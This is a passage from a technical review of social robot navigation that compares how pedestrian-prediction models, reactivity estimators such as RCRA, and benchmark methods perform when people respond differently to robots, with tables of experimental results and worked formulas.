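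### How well predictions hold up near real robots

The most direct evidence of a shift would be a predictor of people's movements that works in human crowds but fails near a robot. Researchers usually measure a predictor's average displacement error, which is the distance between a person's predicted and actual positions, averaged over time. They compare it with the error of a constant-velocity prediction, which assumes everyone keeps their current speed and direction.

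Three experiments took predictors trained on human crowds and used them near real robots. Some of these predictors produce several possible paths, and researchers may score only the one closest to the path the person took. This makes the predictor look more accurate than it is in use, because a robot has to act before it's clear which path is closest.

| Experiment | Constant velocity | Trained on human crowds, one prediction | Trained on human crowds, best of several |
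|---|---|---|---|
| *A Study in Zucker* | 0.20 m | | 0.15–0.16 m |
| Poddar and colleagues, cooperative people | 0.39 m | 0.36 m | 0.26 m |
| Poddar and colleagues, person ignoring the robot | 0.33 m | 0.39 m | 0.28 m |
| Poddar and colleagues, person turning back | 0.46 m | 0.50 m | 0.35 m |
| Stratton and colleagues, Michigan | 1.15 m | 1.20 m | |
| Stratton and colleagues, Toulouse | 0.93 m | 1.09 m | |

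The experiments tested predictions over different lengths of time, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. When researchers scored only the best of several predictions, training on human crowds always helped. When they scored a single prediction, the training helped only when people cooperated with the robot.

We would expect this pattern if the predictors had learned cooperation from human crowds and then predicted it from everyone. But it doesn't prove that the robot caused the errors. Poddar and colleagues told one participant to walk straight ahead and another to turn back suddenly, and both movements would be hard to predict among humans too. A constant-velocity prediction is also hard to beat in ordinary crowds. S-GAN clearly beat it in only one of five standard scenes without robots.

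*A Study in Zucker* comes closer to isolating the robot's effect. Its learned predictors improved on constant velocity by less near a small robot than they did in human crowds. The researchers also compared how strongly people avoid collisions in the two cases. For each possible time to collision τ, they divided how often it occurred between people and the robot by how often it would occur by chance. If this ratio is *g*(τ), the strength of avoidance is

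$$E(\tau)\propto\log\frac{1}{g(\tau)}$$

If people avoid being τ seconds from a collision, *g* is low and *E* is high. In human crowds, *E* rises toward infinity when a collision is less than 0.3 seconds away, because people almost never let a collision get that close. With the robot, *E* levelled off. People seemed willing to come close to colliding with a slow machine 42 centimetres tall, much as they step over a robot vacuum cleaner. A simulator that gives this robot the repulsive force of a person would therefore overestimate how hard people try to avoid it at the last moment. The finding is based on six people, and the researchers warn that it may not apply to large or fast robots.

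Stratton and colleagues tested whether people cooperate when space is tight. Eighty people, working in pairs, built towers from coloured blocks at tables around a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove between the tables. The study used a slim 24.5-kilogram robot in Michigan and a 227-kilogram one in Toulouse. The researchers measured how much each party's movements helped prevent a collision, with negative values for movements that made one more likely.

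| Site | Robot avoiding people | People avoiding the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, small robot | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse, large robot | 0.18 | 0.02 |

People did less than the robot to avoid collisions at both sites, and in Michigan they made collisions slightly more likely on average. They often reached around the small robot to place a block, and it then got stuck near the table and repeatedly got in their way. One planner's predictions were based on the assumption that people and the robot would do equal shares of the work of avoiding each other. In Michigan, these predictions were off by 1.51 metres on average, which was worse than assuming that everyone stood still (1.44 metres). In Toulouse, they were nearly as good as predictions that assumed constant velocity.

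In Goyal and colleagues' hallway, by contrast, people did more than three quarters of the avoiding. The right adjustment to a predictor therefore depends on the place, what people are doing and perhaps the robot's size, so designers can't fix it by making everyone in it a little more or less cooperative. The two sites also had different participants, however, which may explain some of the difference.

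Better predictions did not reliably make the robot better at its job in either Poddar and colleagues' experiment or Stratton and colleagues'. In the block-building task, people and robot together got the most done when the robot ignored people completely, although people felt less comfortable than when its predictor had learned from human crowds. The worked example suggests a possible reason. An average error in metres counts every moment equally, but the robot's success depends on a few moments when it must go or wait. In an example from Stratton and colleagues, a predictor underestimates a person's speed, so the robot calculates that it has time to pass in front and blocks the person's way, even though the error in metres may be small.

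### What a robot can still learn from people

Much of what people do in crowds should also hold around robots. Predictions from human crowds should work reasonably well for people who, like most passers-by in Bonn, don't visibly respond to a robot. A robot can also learn from human data that people take up space, keep walking and rarely turn around without warning. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple policy on just ten of their helmet recordings, and both a car-like robot and a four-legged one used it to avoid obstacles. This is a modest test, since steering around an obstacle doesn't require predicting how people react to robots.

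A robot might also reduce the shift by moving more like a person, as Vassallo and colleagues' adaptive robot did. Human data becomes more useful when people respond to a robot more as they do to each other. But a robot that actively avoids people doesn't always seem to make walking easier for them. In *A Study in Zucker*, two controllers that anticipated collisions disrupted people's walking about as much as one that drove in a straight line. The paper suggests that people could quickly see that the straight-moving robot would not react, so they made small adjustments early. With only six participants, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

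Prediction errors are likely to be largest when people decide differently because they are facing a robot, for example about who goes first, how close to come or whether to stop and look. Average errors can hide this, because most of each recording shows people simply walking. The Zucker recordings would allow a fairer test, since the same six people also crossed the lobby without a robot. Researchers could run the same predictors on both sets and compare the errors only at moments when a collision was possible. It would be better still to compare the robot with a person walking its route at the same speed, so that the six people had the same number of others to avoid in both cases.

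## Predicting how each person will respond to the robot

If a simulator treats a robot as one more pedestrian, its simulated people avoid the robot exactly as they avoid each other. The simplest repair is to give the robot a push of its own in the social force model. Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, wrote the total force on a walker as

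$$\mathbf{F}=\mathbf{f}_{\text{goal}}+\mathbf{f}_{\text{people}}+\mathbf{f}_{\text{obstacles}}+\mathbf{f}_{\text{robot}}$$

and gave every push the same form:

$$f=A\,e^{(d-x)/B}\,\psi$$

Here *x* is the distance between the walker and the other party, *d* is normally the sum of their radii, and ψ weakens the push from anything beside or behind the walker. As in the Osaka simulator, *A* sets the strength of the push and *B* sets its range.

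The researchers estimated these numbers from JRDB, the dataset recorded with sensors on a robot. They used paths more than three metres from the robot to estimate the push between people, and paths that bent around the robot to estimate the robot's push. The robot's strength was 7.93 and a person's was 2, with similar ranges. With a metre of clear space between them, a robot would therefore push a walker more than four times as hard as another person would.

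Shiomi and colleagues had found the opposite for their mall robot, whose push was weaker at its source than a person's. Some of the difference may arise because Agrawal and colleagues fitted the robot's push only to the paths of people who had changed course near it. A simulator that applies this push to everyone will therefore make everyone swerve. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that some people ignore or approach a robot, but left these cases for later work because they were less common in JRDB, though such people were the majority in Bonn.

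On the paths that bent around the robot, the model's average error was 0.75 metres when it treated the robot as a pedestrian and 0.59 metres when it gave the robot its own push. That is a useful improvement for this group, though JRDB has very few such paths.

A separate push also lets designers simulate the same crowd with and without the robot's influence, and measure how far the robot moves people off their paths. Agrawal and colleagues trained a robot with a penalty for this disturbance. On a simulated pavement, the largest gap between the two versions of a pedestrian's path averaged roughly 0.69 metres, compared with 0.78 for a robot trained without the penalty. But the penalty depends on the simulated push being accurate. If the push is too strong, the robot will learn to keep further away than people need.

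### Five networks, and three kinds of response

In PeRoI, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the formulas with five small neural networks, in a model called NeuRoSFM. One network, trained on people walking in straight lines, computes the pull toward the goal. Three others compute the pushes from obstacles, people in view and the robot, and the fifth computes a pull that keeps a person near their group. The model adds the five forces to predict the person's next movement.

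The robot network was trained only on people who avoided a robot. For neutral people, the model leaves out the network's push away from the robot and treats the robot as an ordinary obstacle, so they still walk around it. For attracted people, the model makes the robot a temporary goal. They walk toward it for the average time attraction lasted in the data, then continue to their original destination.

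None of the five networks predicts which of these responses a new person will show. The robot network receives only the distance and direction to the robot, so it predicts the same effect on people whether a robot at a given position is making room or holding its course. Vassallo and colleagues' experiments suggest that people respond to the two differently.

The researchers compared the model's average errors with those of the plain social force model and the 2024 version with a robot push:

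| Dataset | Plain model | Robot push added | NeuRoSFM | NeuRoSFM's improvement on the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeRoI | 1.118 m | 1.117 m | 0.744 m | 33% |
| JRDB | 0.412 m | 0.336 m | 0.217 m | 47% |
| ETH | 0.616 m | 0.616 m | 0.474 m | 23% |

(Errors are larger on PeRoI partly because its paths are longer, at about nine seconds on average.)

ETH contains no robots, so the 23% improvement there must come from better predictions of how people respond to goals, groups and each other. The same networks probably explain much of the improvement on the other two datasets. The paper mentions versions of NeuRoSFM without the robot force and without the group force, but reports errors only for the full model, so readers can't tell how much each force contributes.

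Adding a robot push to the plain model reduced the average error on PeRoI by about a millimetre. That average may include many people who weren't affected by a robot, which would hide a larger benefit for the rest. But if 6% of the test paths showed a visible response, as in the whole dataset, the improvement for those people would be at most about three centimetres. Using the same push for everyone seems to help little when most people don't respond and some come closer.

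### Estimating who will make room

A robot could do better by working out from each person's movements whether they are taking account of it. In October 2026, Santjoko and colleagues published a method for this called RCRA (reactivity-conditioned residual adaptation). It starts from Yao and colleagues' cautious policy, which learned to navigate among simulated people who ignored the robot. Santjoko's team froze this policy so that later training could not erase its caution.

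They then trained a small correction among people who made room. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of weights, $W_0$. The correction adds a second table, which is the product of a column of numbers *A* and a row of numbers *B*:

$$W=W_0+\kappa AB$$

The correction uses low-rank adaptation, which can adjust a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs using only 512 numbers, although the layer has 65,536 weights. The whole correction has about 3,500 numbers, compared with 2.5 million in the frozen policy, and it changes only the parts of the policy that relate people to the robot and choose the robot's movement. The scale κ sets the strength of the correction. When κ is 0, the robot drives cautiously, and when κ is 1, it drives as it learned to among people who make room.

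To set κ, a separate network looks at about two seconds of each person's movement, along with what the robot and the people nearby were doing. It then estimates the probability *b* that the person is reacting to the robot. People who are close and in front matter most, so each estimate gets a weight:

$$w=\left(1-\frac{d}{5}\right)\cos\frac{\theta}{2}$$

where *d* is the person's distance in metres, up to five, and θ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the person. In its standard setting, κ is the weighted average of the estimates:

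$$\kappa=\frac{\sum w\,b}{\sum w}$$

Suppose one person is a metre straight ahead and probably not reacting (*b* = 0.1), while another is three metres away, directly to one side, and probably reacting (*b* = 0.9).

| Person | Distance | Angle | *b* | *w* | *wb* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 1 m | 0° | 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.080 |
| To one side | 3 m | 90° | 0.9 | 0.283 | 0.255 |
| Total | | | | 1.083 | 0.335 |

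Dividing 0.335 by 1.083 gives a κ of 0.31, so the robot drives fairly cautiously. A simple average of the two estimates would have given 0.5. If the two people swapped places, κ would rise to 0.69. When nobody is within range, the robot uses the full correction and takes a direct route.

However, in a weighted average, several cooperative people can outweigh one who won't move. Suppose the same unresponsive person is a metre ahead, and four people who probably are reacting stand two metres away at 45 degrees. Then κ is also 0.69, even though the robot is still most likely to hit the unresponsive person. The policy still receives that person's position and predicted path, so the robot won't necessarily hit them, but it will drive mostly as if people were going to make room.

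### The Bayesian alternative

Santjoko and colleagues compared their estimator with an earlier method from Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*. The earlier method assumes that people choose movements with the lowest total cost:

$$Q_{\text{goal}}+\beta\,Q_{\text{safety}}$$

The first cost is high for movements that don't bring the person toward their goal, and the second is high when the person is close to the robot. β is 1 for someone who is aware of the danger and willing to avoid it, and 0 for someone who hasn't noticed or leaves the avoiding to the robot. After each movement *u*, the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

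$$P(\beta=1\mid u)=\frac{P(u\mid\beta=1)\,P(\beta=1)}{P(u\mid\beta=1)\,P(\beta=1)+P(u\mid\beta=0)\,P(\beta=0)}$$

For example, suppose an aware person has a 60% chance of slowing down at this point and an unaware person has a 20% chance. If the robot starts with a 50% belief that the person is aware, that belief rises to 75% when the person slows down, and to 90% if they slow down again.

The belief doesn't change when both kinds of person would do the same thing, as they usually would when the robot is far away. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues therefore argue that a robot can't learn enough just by watching, so it should send a signal and see how the person responds. In their simulation, a self-driving car flashed its high beams at a pedestrian crossing the road. When a pedestrian who had not noticed the car ran back to the pavement, the car could continue without stopping.

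Santjoko and colleagues tested only the watching part of this method, without the signal that its designers considered important. But they also gave it an advantage by giving it each simulated person's destination, information that a real robot would rarely have and that their own estimator did not need.

Averaged over five simulated conditions, the new estimator was right 84.8% of the time and the Bayesian method 72.2%. Mistaking an unresponsive person for a responsive one is the more dangerous error, since the robot may then count on them to move. When everyone ignored the robot, the new estimator made this mistake in 12.6% of cases and the Bayesian method in 27.4%.

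The new estimator was right only 77.3% of the time when the robot first acted on its estimates. Its estimates changed how the robot drove, which led to encounters that were missing from its training data. The researchers collected these encounters, added the correct labels from the simulator and retrained the estimator. Three rounds of this raised its accuracy to 84.8%. A robot on a real pavement would need another source of correct labels, because it would have no simulator.

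### What the estimates buy in simulation

All five conditions had 20 simulated pedestrians steering by ORCA in a 12-metre square. In one condition nobody reacted to the robot, and in another everyone did. In a third, half of the people reacted, scattered at random among those who didn't. In a fourth, the two groups were in separate areas. In the last, each person had a 5% chance every quarter of a second of switching between reacting and not reacting, which meant a switch about once every five seconds on average.

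Santjoko and colleagues compared RCRA with the cautious policy, a policy trained only among cooperative people, and a policy trained in all five conditions without estimates of who was reacting. The table gives each policy's success rate and its average path length in successful runs.

| Pedestrians | Cautious | Cooperative training | Training in all five | RCRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 97.2%, 16.5 m | 59.5%, 11.6 m | 91.9%, 15.1 m | 95.5%, 15.8 m |
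| Everyone reacts | 100%, 16.2 m | 99.2%, 10.7 m | 99.5%, 13.9 m | 99.3%, 11.0 m |
| Half react, scattered | 98.6%, 16.6 m | 82.4%, 11.3 m | 96.7%, 14.6 m | 96.1%, 13.6 m |
| Separate areas | 97.1%, 15.4 m | 82.9%, 10.8 m | 97.6%, 14.7 m | 94.9%, 13.0 m |
| People switch | 98.9%, 16.4 m | 81.8%, 11.6 m | 97.0%, 14.7 m | 94.5%, 14.1 m |
| Average | 98.4%, 16.2 m | 81.2%, 11.2 m | 96.5%, 14.6 m | 96.1%, 13.5 m |

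RCRA performed best when everyone in the crowd behaved the same way. Its paths were nearly as short as those of the policy trained for cooperation when everyone reacted, and it was nearly as safe as the cautious policy when nobody did. On average, its paths were 16.7% shorter than the cautious policy's and 7.3% shorter than those of the policy trained in all five conditions.

RCRA did less well in the three conditions that combined both kinds of people, which are probably closer to a real street. It collided with someone in 4.9% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for the policy trained in all five conditions and 1.8% for the cautious policy. A designer would have to decide whether saving a metre or two is worth colliding nearly three times as often as the cautious policy.

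The paper's results also suggest that judging each person added little in those three conditions. The researchers ran the correction at fixed strengths, without estimating anything. On average, a fixed κ of 0.2 gave a success rate of 97.5% and paths of 14.4 metres, while a κ of 0.6 gave 93.3% and 12.5 metres. By linear interpolation, a fixed strength that matched RCRA's average path of 13.6 metres would succeed in about 95.6% of runs, compared with 95.1% for RCRA.

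When the researchers gave RCRA the true labels instead of estimates, it succeeded in 96.4% of these runs, about a percentage point above the line. So knowing exactly who was reacting helped only slightly in a mixed crowd, and the estimator's mistakes seem to have cancelled that benefit. RCRA's main advantage is that the same robot can work in both a cooperative crowd and an indifferent one without anyone resetting it.

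The cautious policy is also easy to beat on path length. Yao and colleagues train it with a limit on how far the robot may intrude into the space around people and where they might go next. Santjoko and colleagues kept this limit at 0.4, the strictest value in Yao and colleagues' comparison. In that comparison, relaxing the limit to 0.6 shortened the robot's paths by 9% among people who ignored the robot, and lowered the success rate by only a quarter of a percentage point. These results come from one trained model at each setting, so the exact figures could vary. Still, making the original policy slightly less strict might have saved some of the distance that RCRA saved.

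### Real paths and a real robot

Santjoko and colleagues tested the estimator on real people using PeRoI's recordings of the moving four-legged robot. They counted people who avoided the robot as reactive and neutral people as non-reactive, which left 59 reactive paths and 149 non-reactive ones. They trained a smaller version of the estimator on 70% of the paths and tested it on the rest.

Since most people were neutral, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the estimator's accuracy on avoiding cases and its accuracy on neutral cases. Always guessing "neutral" would score 50%. The new estimator scored 73.0% and the Bayesian method 68.8%, even though the Bayesian method received the end of each person's path as their goal.

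This shows that people's movements contain some information about whether they are avoiding a robot. But the test set had only about 62 paths, about 18 of them from people who avoided the robot. Classifying one more of those 18 people correctly would raise the score by nearly three percentage points, so the difference between the methods could be due to one or two people. The estimator also learned from other paths at the same sites, so the test doesn't show that an estimator trained in simulation would work on real people.

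The labels also limit the result, because "neutral" includes people who never came close enough to the robot to need to respond. These people might well give way if their path crossed the robot's.

The researchers then ran the policy on a wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, and specified which pedestrians would react instead of having the policy estimate this. In 30 trials per policy, the robot drove among three virtual pedestrians, two of whom reacted to it. RCRA succeeded in all 30, while the policy trained for cooperation succeeded in 23. RCRA's paths were also 26.3% shorter than the cautious policy's. In separate demonstrations, real people followed instructions either to yield or to keep walking.

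These trials show that the correction works on a physical robot when the labels are right. They don't test the hardest part, working out the labels while the robot drives among people who have received no instructions. Santjoko and colleagues leave this for later work and suggest adding body orientation and gaze to the estimator. The experiments on mutual hesitation support that idea, since head direction was the best predictor of whether two walkers would hesitate.

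### Training for variety without labels

Another approach is to train the robot among many kinds of people without explicitly estimating who is reacting. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes a policy of this kind. Each simulated person has a hidden probability of responding to the robot when it is close enough and in view. The policy receives only the positions of surrounding people relative to the robot, and has a memory of earlier moments from which it can pick up how they are behaving.

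Training starts with an average response probability of 0.8. Whenever the robot succeeds often enough, the simulator lowers the probability, until nobody responds at all. The researchers then tested the policy with 20 people at three levels of responsiveness:

| Average response probability | Success | Collisions | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (high) | 99% | 1% | 19.8 m |
| 0.5 (medium) | 97% | 3% | 20.1 m |
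| 0.3 (low) | 94% | 6% | 20.5 m |

At the low level, the best of the other methods tested succeeded in 82% of runs. With 30 people who never responded, H2INT succeeded in 88%. In three crowd layouts not used in its training, its success rates were between 91% and 99%.

H2INT is therefore robust when people stop cooperating, but it seems to benefit little when they do cooperate. Its paths were only 4% shorter at the high level than among 20 people who never responded, while RCRA's were 14% shorter when half of the people reacted than when nobody did. This comparison is rough because the simulations differ, but H2INT's small gain fits its training, which ended among people who ignored the robot. Shen and colleagues did not compare H2INT with Yao and colleagues' cautious policy, and their only real-world evidence is one illustrated run in an exhibition venue.

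Earlier researchers trained robots for people who are unpredictable, which is broader than being unresponsive. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, mixed random movement into ORCA:

$$\mathbf{a}=(1-\rho)\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{ORCA}}+\rho\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{random}}$$

A person with a ρ of 0 follows ORCA exactly, and a higher ρ makes them more erratic. The researchers raised the maximum ρ from 0 to 0.5 during training. A small network estimates each person's ρ from their movements, and the reward penalises the robot for coming within ρ + 0.2 metres of them. The robot therefore learns to stay at least 0.2 metres from a predictable person and 0.7 metres from someone with a ρ of 0.5.

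In 100 simulated scenes with people who followed three different rules, the original policy collided 153 times and the new one 28 times, a reduction of 82%. Random movement in training reduced collisions to 39 by itself, but it made the robot too cautious around everyone. Adding the estimates about each person without the wider margins raised collisions to 84. The estimates helped only when the wider margins were added too. The robot was then safer than with random movement alone, and quicker in the hardest scenes.

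This method gives each person their own margin, so cooperative bystanders don't reduce the margin around someone who is about to walk into the robot. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, labelling each person as cooperative or uncooperative. The robot keeps further from uncooperative people and also uses the labels to choose how many steps ahead to plan. Like RCRA's estimator, theirs learned from simulator-generated labels.

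A wrong prediction doesn't always mean the robot should keep farther away, though. If a robot expects a person to keep walking and they step aside for it, the prediction is wrong but the robot has more room. Santjoko and colleagues make this point about methods that widen the margin whenever predictions fail, including Yao and colleagues'. Such methods will also make a robot back away from people who are trying to let it through.

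### People who come closer

These methods all leave out people who come up to a robot to look at it, test it or block it. RCRA labels each person as either reactive or non-reactive. A child who walks up to a robot and stands in front of it is taking account of it. If the estimator classed the child as reactive, κ would rise and the robot would drive as though the child were about to make room. If it classed the child as non-reactive, the robot would take a cautious detour, and the child could step in front of it again.

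We don't know which label the estimator would assign to such a child, because the data it was given included none. In their test on PeRoI, Santjoko and colleagues left out the 18 people who approached the robot, since approaching is a response but not a way of yielding. That was reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a robot on a pavement will still have to deal with people who approach it.

The hospital example shows what the label hides. There, going first was worthwhile only if the person would yield with a probability above 0.85. Suppose two people each have a 90% chance of reacting to the robot:

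| | Yields | Keeps walking | Blocks the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse on the way to a ward | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A child who wants to play | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

*b* is 0.9 for both the nurse and the child, but the robot should go ahead of only the nurse. Waiting for the child would also be a poor choice, since the child may stay for minutes. A robot would need a separate probability for each response, and a separate plan for people who block it.

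Some other models come a little closer. NeuRoSFM includes people who approach, but they always leave after a set time. Pohland and colleagues' policy was trained only with people who kept moving, so in a small test on a physical robot it recognised people who stood still or stopped as unpredictable and gave them more space. It would probably also give more space to a child who blocked it, but it would treat the child just like someone who had stopped to read a message. The researchers note that keeping a distance works less well in tight spaces. The Osaka planner did predict hostile responses, but only to decide when and where the robot should flee.

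The simulations also leave out how the robot's driving changes people's responses. In RCRA's simulations, a person's label stays the same or changes at random. In H2INT's, the robot's movements don't affect how likely a person is to respond. When RCRA raises κ and drives more assertively, it may change the behaviour it has just estimated.

Better labels would need different recordings, since PeRoI's filters removed people who lingered or circled, and the Osaka team's 19 cases of abuse are too few to train a network like RCRA's estimator. Researchers could start by keeping the paths they now discard and labelling what each person did when the robot tried to get past.

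## Testing navigation against different kinds of pedestrian

Designers need to know how a robot copes with different kinds of people before it meets them on a pavement. One easy test is to replay a recording. A simulator moves each pedestrian along a path that a real person once walked, and the robot has to find a way through. The people in the recording never saw the robot, so if it cuts in front of a simulated pedestrian, that pedestrian carries on at the same speed, through the robot if necessary. Replay can therefore test whether a robot keeps out of people's way, but not how people respond to it. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* that recorded movement stops being realistic as soon as the simulation departs from the original scene.

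Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2021) built *SocNavBench*, a test of this kind, from ETH and a similar set of recordings called UCY. The test has 33 scenes of up to a minute each, with 44 pedestrians on average. They chose replay because any model of how people react contains assumptions, such as how fast people like to walk and how close they let others come. They also assume that people preferred the paths they were recorded taking, so they consider a robot to have navigated badly if it comes close enough that it would have disturbed someone.

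They think this assumption is reasonable for dense streams of people on a wide pavement, or for a hospital laundry robot that should always give way to staff and patients. They accept that it fails in a supermarket aisle, where a shopper walking down the middle would normally move to one side. A replayed shopper never moves over, so a robot that relies on shoppers making room gets stuck or collides with them.

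Replay also puts some navigation methods at a disadvantage. Replayed people don't avoid the robot, so Biswas and colleagues changed ORCA to make the robot do all the avoiding. With this change, the robot reached its goal without hitting anyone in 24 of the 33 scenes. A planner based on the social force model succeeded in 32, and one that ignored people succeeded in 9. A learned policy called SA-CADRL, which earlier researchers had tested among agents that all followed the same policy, succeeded in 18. SA-CADRL may have done poorly because it depends on others to help avoid collisions, and replayed people don't. Biswas and colleagues suggest instead that the scenes were more crowded than those it had trained on. The replay results can't distinguish between these explanations.

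Some researchers therefore test a robot with both recorded and reactive pedestrians. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, replayed recorded pedestrians and then ran the same scenes with simulated people who used ORCA to avoid the robot. They kept the replay test partly because people may overlook a small robot and react too late. *Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2021) also uses both tests, and argues that a robot crossing dense traffic has to expect people to react. Santjoko and colleagues mixed reactive and non-reactive people in one crowd. But all the reactive people in these tests follow the same rule, so none is in more of a hurry or more wary of robots than the rest.

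### Comparing a walk with and without the robot

A robot can reach its goal quickly and safely by making everyone else wait. Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021), in *Crowd against the machine*, were surprised that most earlier evaluations did not measure how efficiently the crowd moved. The most direct measure is added delay, which is a person's pedestrian delay calculated from two runs of the same scene:

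$$\Delta T=T_{\text{robot}}-T_{\text{no robot}}$$

Suppose ten people each take 20 seconds to cross a hall when no robot is there. Robot A blocks one of them for six seconds and doesn't affect the others. Robot B delays each of the ten people by one second.

| | Time for nine people | Time for the tenth | Mean delay | Worst-decile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 20 s | 26 s | 0.6 s | 6 s |
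| Robot B | 21 s | 21 s | 1 s | 1 s |

Worst-decile delay is the average delay for the most delayed tenth of people, which here is one person. Robot A has the lower mean delay but a much higher worst-decile delay. Someone choosing between the two robots would want both numbers, especially if the most delayed person is likely to be someone who can't easily step around a robot.

Delay can miss some kinds of disturbance. A pedestrian who hurries past because the robot frightens them may have a negative delay. If the robot blocks a pedestrian until the simulation ends, they have no finishing time, so they are left out of the average.

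Another approach is to measure how far the robot moves people off their paths, as Agrawal and colleagues did by simulating a crowd with and without the robot's push. Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, trained a real robot to keep this deviation small. A neural network predicts where the nearest moving person will go over the next eight steps, first if the robot follows its plan and then if it stops where it is. The penalty is the average squared distance between the two predicted paths:

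$$J=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{h}}_i^{\,\text{stop}}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i^{\,\text{plan}}\right\rVert^2$$

If the paths are 0.2 metres apart at every step, the penalty is 0.04. If the robot plans to stop, the two paths are identical and the penalty is zero, even if the robot is standing in a doorway. The penalty would therefore have been zero for the airport cleaning robot while it stood in front of a mother and her child. Hirose and colleagues note that the comparison could instead be with a scene that has no robot, which would correct this.

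To train the predictor, the researchers ran robots built on Roomba vacuum cleaners through university buildings for 75 hours, which produced over 4,000 encounters. During half of the data collection, they rewarded the robots for approaching people. The predictor's squared error was 43% lower after training on data from that half than after training only on pedestrians simulated with a social force model.

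In 15 test runs, the finished robot hit people once, while a version without the new penalties hit them 20 times. The improvement can't be credited to the deviation penalty alone, because the researchers added a penalty for entering personal space at the same time. They also asked the pedestrians to walk around near the robot. The robot had learned to leave people's paths undisturbed, but the researchers didn't report how far people strayed from their paths, only collisions and time spent in personal space.

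### Six hundred invented pedestrians

A comparison of two robots might give a different result if the people around them were more cautious or more hurried. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) tested this in simulation by changing only the pedestrians.

They started with 600 synthetic personas, short invented records of a person's patience, attitude to risk, trust in technology, mobility and other traits. They gave each record to a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and asked whether this person would continue, slow, stop, yield, pass or take a detour in each of eight encounters with a robot. The model then rated the person on seven five-point scales, such as how much room they wanted and how willing they were to wait.

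A fixed formula turned the answers into seven numbers that control a simulated walker: preferred speed, clearance from the robot, strength of avoidance, readiness to yield, reaction delay, the distance at which a detour begins, and willingness to use small gaps. Clearance, for example, runs from 0.30 to 1.20 metres. A persona with the second-highest rating for clearance is three quarters of the way along that range and gets

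$$0.30+0.75\times(1.20-0.30)=0.975\text{ metres}$$

Tan and colleagues then put together eight populations, some of which overlap:

| Population | Personas |
|---|---|
| Everyone identical, with the median values | 1 |
| All personas mixed | 600 |
| Facing a deadline or emergency | 49 |
| Needing mobility support | 45 |
| Very cautious | 170 |
| Low trust in robots | 197 |
| In little or no hurry | 202 |
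| The same 202, now with a deadline | 202 |

Each population met three robot controllers. The reactive controller adjusts its path only when a conflict is close, the early-yielding controller pulls aside and waits, and the third steers by ORCA. The encounters had 312 starting arrangements and included sidewalks, crossings and bottlenecks of different widths. Running each arrangement with every population and controller took 7,488 runs, and another 2,496 runs without a robot provided the baseline for delay.

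| Average over all runs | Reactive | Early yielding | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Robot hit a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Robot's travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Mean pedestrian delay | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Worst-decile delay | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

Pulling aside for people helped them surprisingly little. The robot that yielded early took over five seconds longer than the reactive one, yet it saved pedestrians only a fifth of a second on average and hit them twice as often. ORCA's low delays may be partly an artefact, because the simulated pedestrians in these runs also used ORCA to steer.

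The main question was how often changing the population reversed the ranking of two controllers. The best-controlled comparison used the same 202 personas and changed only the time-pressure entry in their records, setting it to a deadline.

| Comparison | Reversals by robot travel time | By mean pedestrian delay | By worst-decile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 202 personas, with and without a deadline | 8.6% | 22.4% | 23.9% |
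| All 28 pairs of populations | 8.7% | 25.8% | 24.8% |
| All pairs, only where every robot finished | 5.0% | 21.5% | 22.1% |
| Smaller test, ORCA pedestrians | 3.2% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Smaller test, different walking model | 2.4% | 35.2% | 34.6% |

The deadline reduced the delay that the reactive and ORCA robots caused, but increased the delay that the early-yielding robot caused. A designer who compared only the robots' travel times would have missed most of these changes. Repeating the deadline test with another language model gave similar rates.

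However, these percentages don't measure how often a ranking would fail on a real street. Nobody fitted the personas' answers, or the formula that turns them into movement, to observations of real people. The deadline result depends on a language model's prediction of how a hurried person would answer, and the deadline changed at least one answer for 201 of the 202 personas. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not estimate how deadlines affect real pedestrians.

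The last two rows of the table support this warning. They cover the same scenes and personas, but switching the software that moves the pedestrians more than tripled the reversals in mean delay. In another check, the researchers shuffled the walking profiles among the personas, so that the "cautious" group, for instance, was no longer especially cautious. Reversals in mean delay fell from 28.4% to 19.8%. Since about a fifth of the rankings still reversed after shuffling, many reversals may depend on which individuals appear in a few short scenes. This can't explain the deadline result, however, because the same personas fill the same places there.

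Some reversals may also be too small to matter. The researchers ranked one controller above another whenever their delays differed by more than 0.02 seconds, and they don't report how large the differences were when the order changed. But the choice of pedestrian population shifted mean delay by 2.23 seconds in spaces 1.8 metres wide, far more than the average gap between any two controllers. In spaces 4.2 metres wide, the shift was only half a second. The study is convincing evidence that a ranking can change with the kind of pedestrian, particularly where space is tight, and that a test with only one kind won't reveal this.

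### What a field test would need

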